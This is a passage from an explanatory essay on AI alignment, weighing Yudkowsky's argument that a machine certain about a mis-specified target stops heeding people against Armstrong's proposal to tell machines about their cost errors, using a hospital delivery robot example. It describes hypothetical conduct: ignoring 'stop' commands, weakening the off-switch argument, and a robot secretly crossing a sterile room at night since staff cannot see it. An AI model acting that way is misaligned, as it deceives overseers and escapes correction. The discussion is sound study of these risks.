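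### Certainty about the wrong target

Yudkowsky objects more generally to relying on uncertainty, because designers must first define what the machine is uncertain about. This definition, the *formal target*, may differ from what people care about. As the machine learns, its estimate gets closer to the formal target, but not necessarily to the true cost.

In his example, designers define human values by some formula about human brains. At first the machine has little information about brains, so when people tell it not to kill the cat, it treats this as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the formula implies giving people heroin. The machine is no longer uncertain, so people shouting "stop" give it no new information.

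The hospital could make a similar mistake by defining the true cost as the staff's complaints about a delivery. At first the robot would listen carefully to the staff. Once it could predict their complaints perfectly, it might find that they don't complain when it crosses a sterile room at night, because they don't know it has done so.

This is Goodhart's curse again, since the search favours plans where the machine is confident but wrong about the cost. It also exposes a weakness in the off-switch argument, because the robot has less incentive to wait as it becomes more certain.

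If designers made the uncertainty permanent, no evidence could reduce it, including people's objections, so the machine would again have no reason to heed them. If designers instead made the machine so cautious that it never underestimated its own errors, Yudkowsky expects that it might never act, or that programmers would get tired of this and switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. The search would then look for mistakes in their judgement of what was safe. In the gambling experiment, the most cautious oracle rejected almost everything, which is a small example of the first outcome.

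Cohen and Hutter's agent partly escapes this dilemma. It can never rule out that an unprecedented event would be disastrous, but it still learns from the mentor and from everything else it sees. Its protection doesn't depend on anyone having defined harm correctly. However, the reward is a formal target, and if it assigns the wrong value to something familiar, such as weaving, the agent can become certain of the wrong answer, as Yudkowsky describes.

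### Building in what designers know about their mistakes

Armstrong replies in *All I know is Goodhart* that designers usually know something about how their stated costs are wrong, and can give the machine that information. Let H(a) again be the amount by which the true cost of an action a exceeds its stated cost. If the machine assigns every pattern of errors the same probability as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average, and it just minimises the stated cost.

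But suppose the designers are sure that taking the action with the lowest stated cost, a*, would be worse than some default, such as waiting. Then

`H(a*) − H(wait) > C(wait) − C(a*)`

For the sterile room, the right side is 6 − 2 = 4. If the robot thought H was zero for waiting and equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10 for the room, this fact would leave 10 as the only possible value for the room. The room's expected cost would rise from 2 to 12, and the robot would no longer cross it. A more capable machine can usually find an action with a lower stated cost, which makes the right side larger, so the same fact rules out more of the possible errors.

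A commenter on the post objects that the machine will find a very different plan that scores well and isn't affected by this fact. In the hospital, the robot might cut through the scrub room next door. If that route's stated cost is 2.5 and the robot's beliefs about errors in it are still symmetric, its expected cost is also 2.5, so the robot takes it. The commenter suggests extending the rule to every plan that scores too well, but worries that this may only be a complicated way to describe a satisficer. The extended rule would also rule out the staff lift.

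Armstrong accepts that one fact isn't enough and wants to give the machine more of what people know. Telling the robot that errors in nearby rooms tend to be similar, for example, would keep it out of the scrub room too. This is good advice, and it shows that a machine with an imperfect cost need not minimise it blindly. But Yudkowsky's objection is about mistakes that the designers don't know they have made, which can include mistakes in what they tell the machine about errors in its cost.
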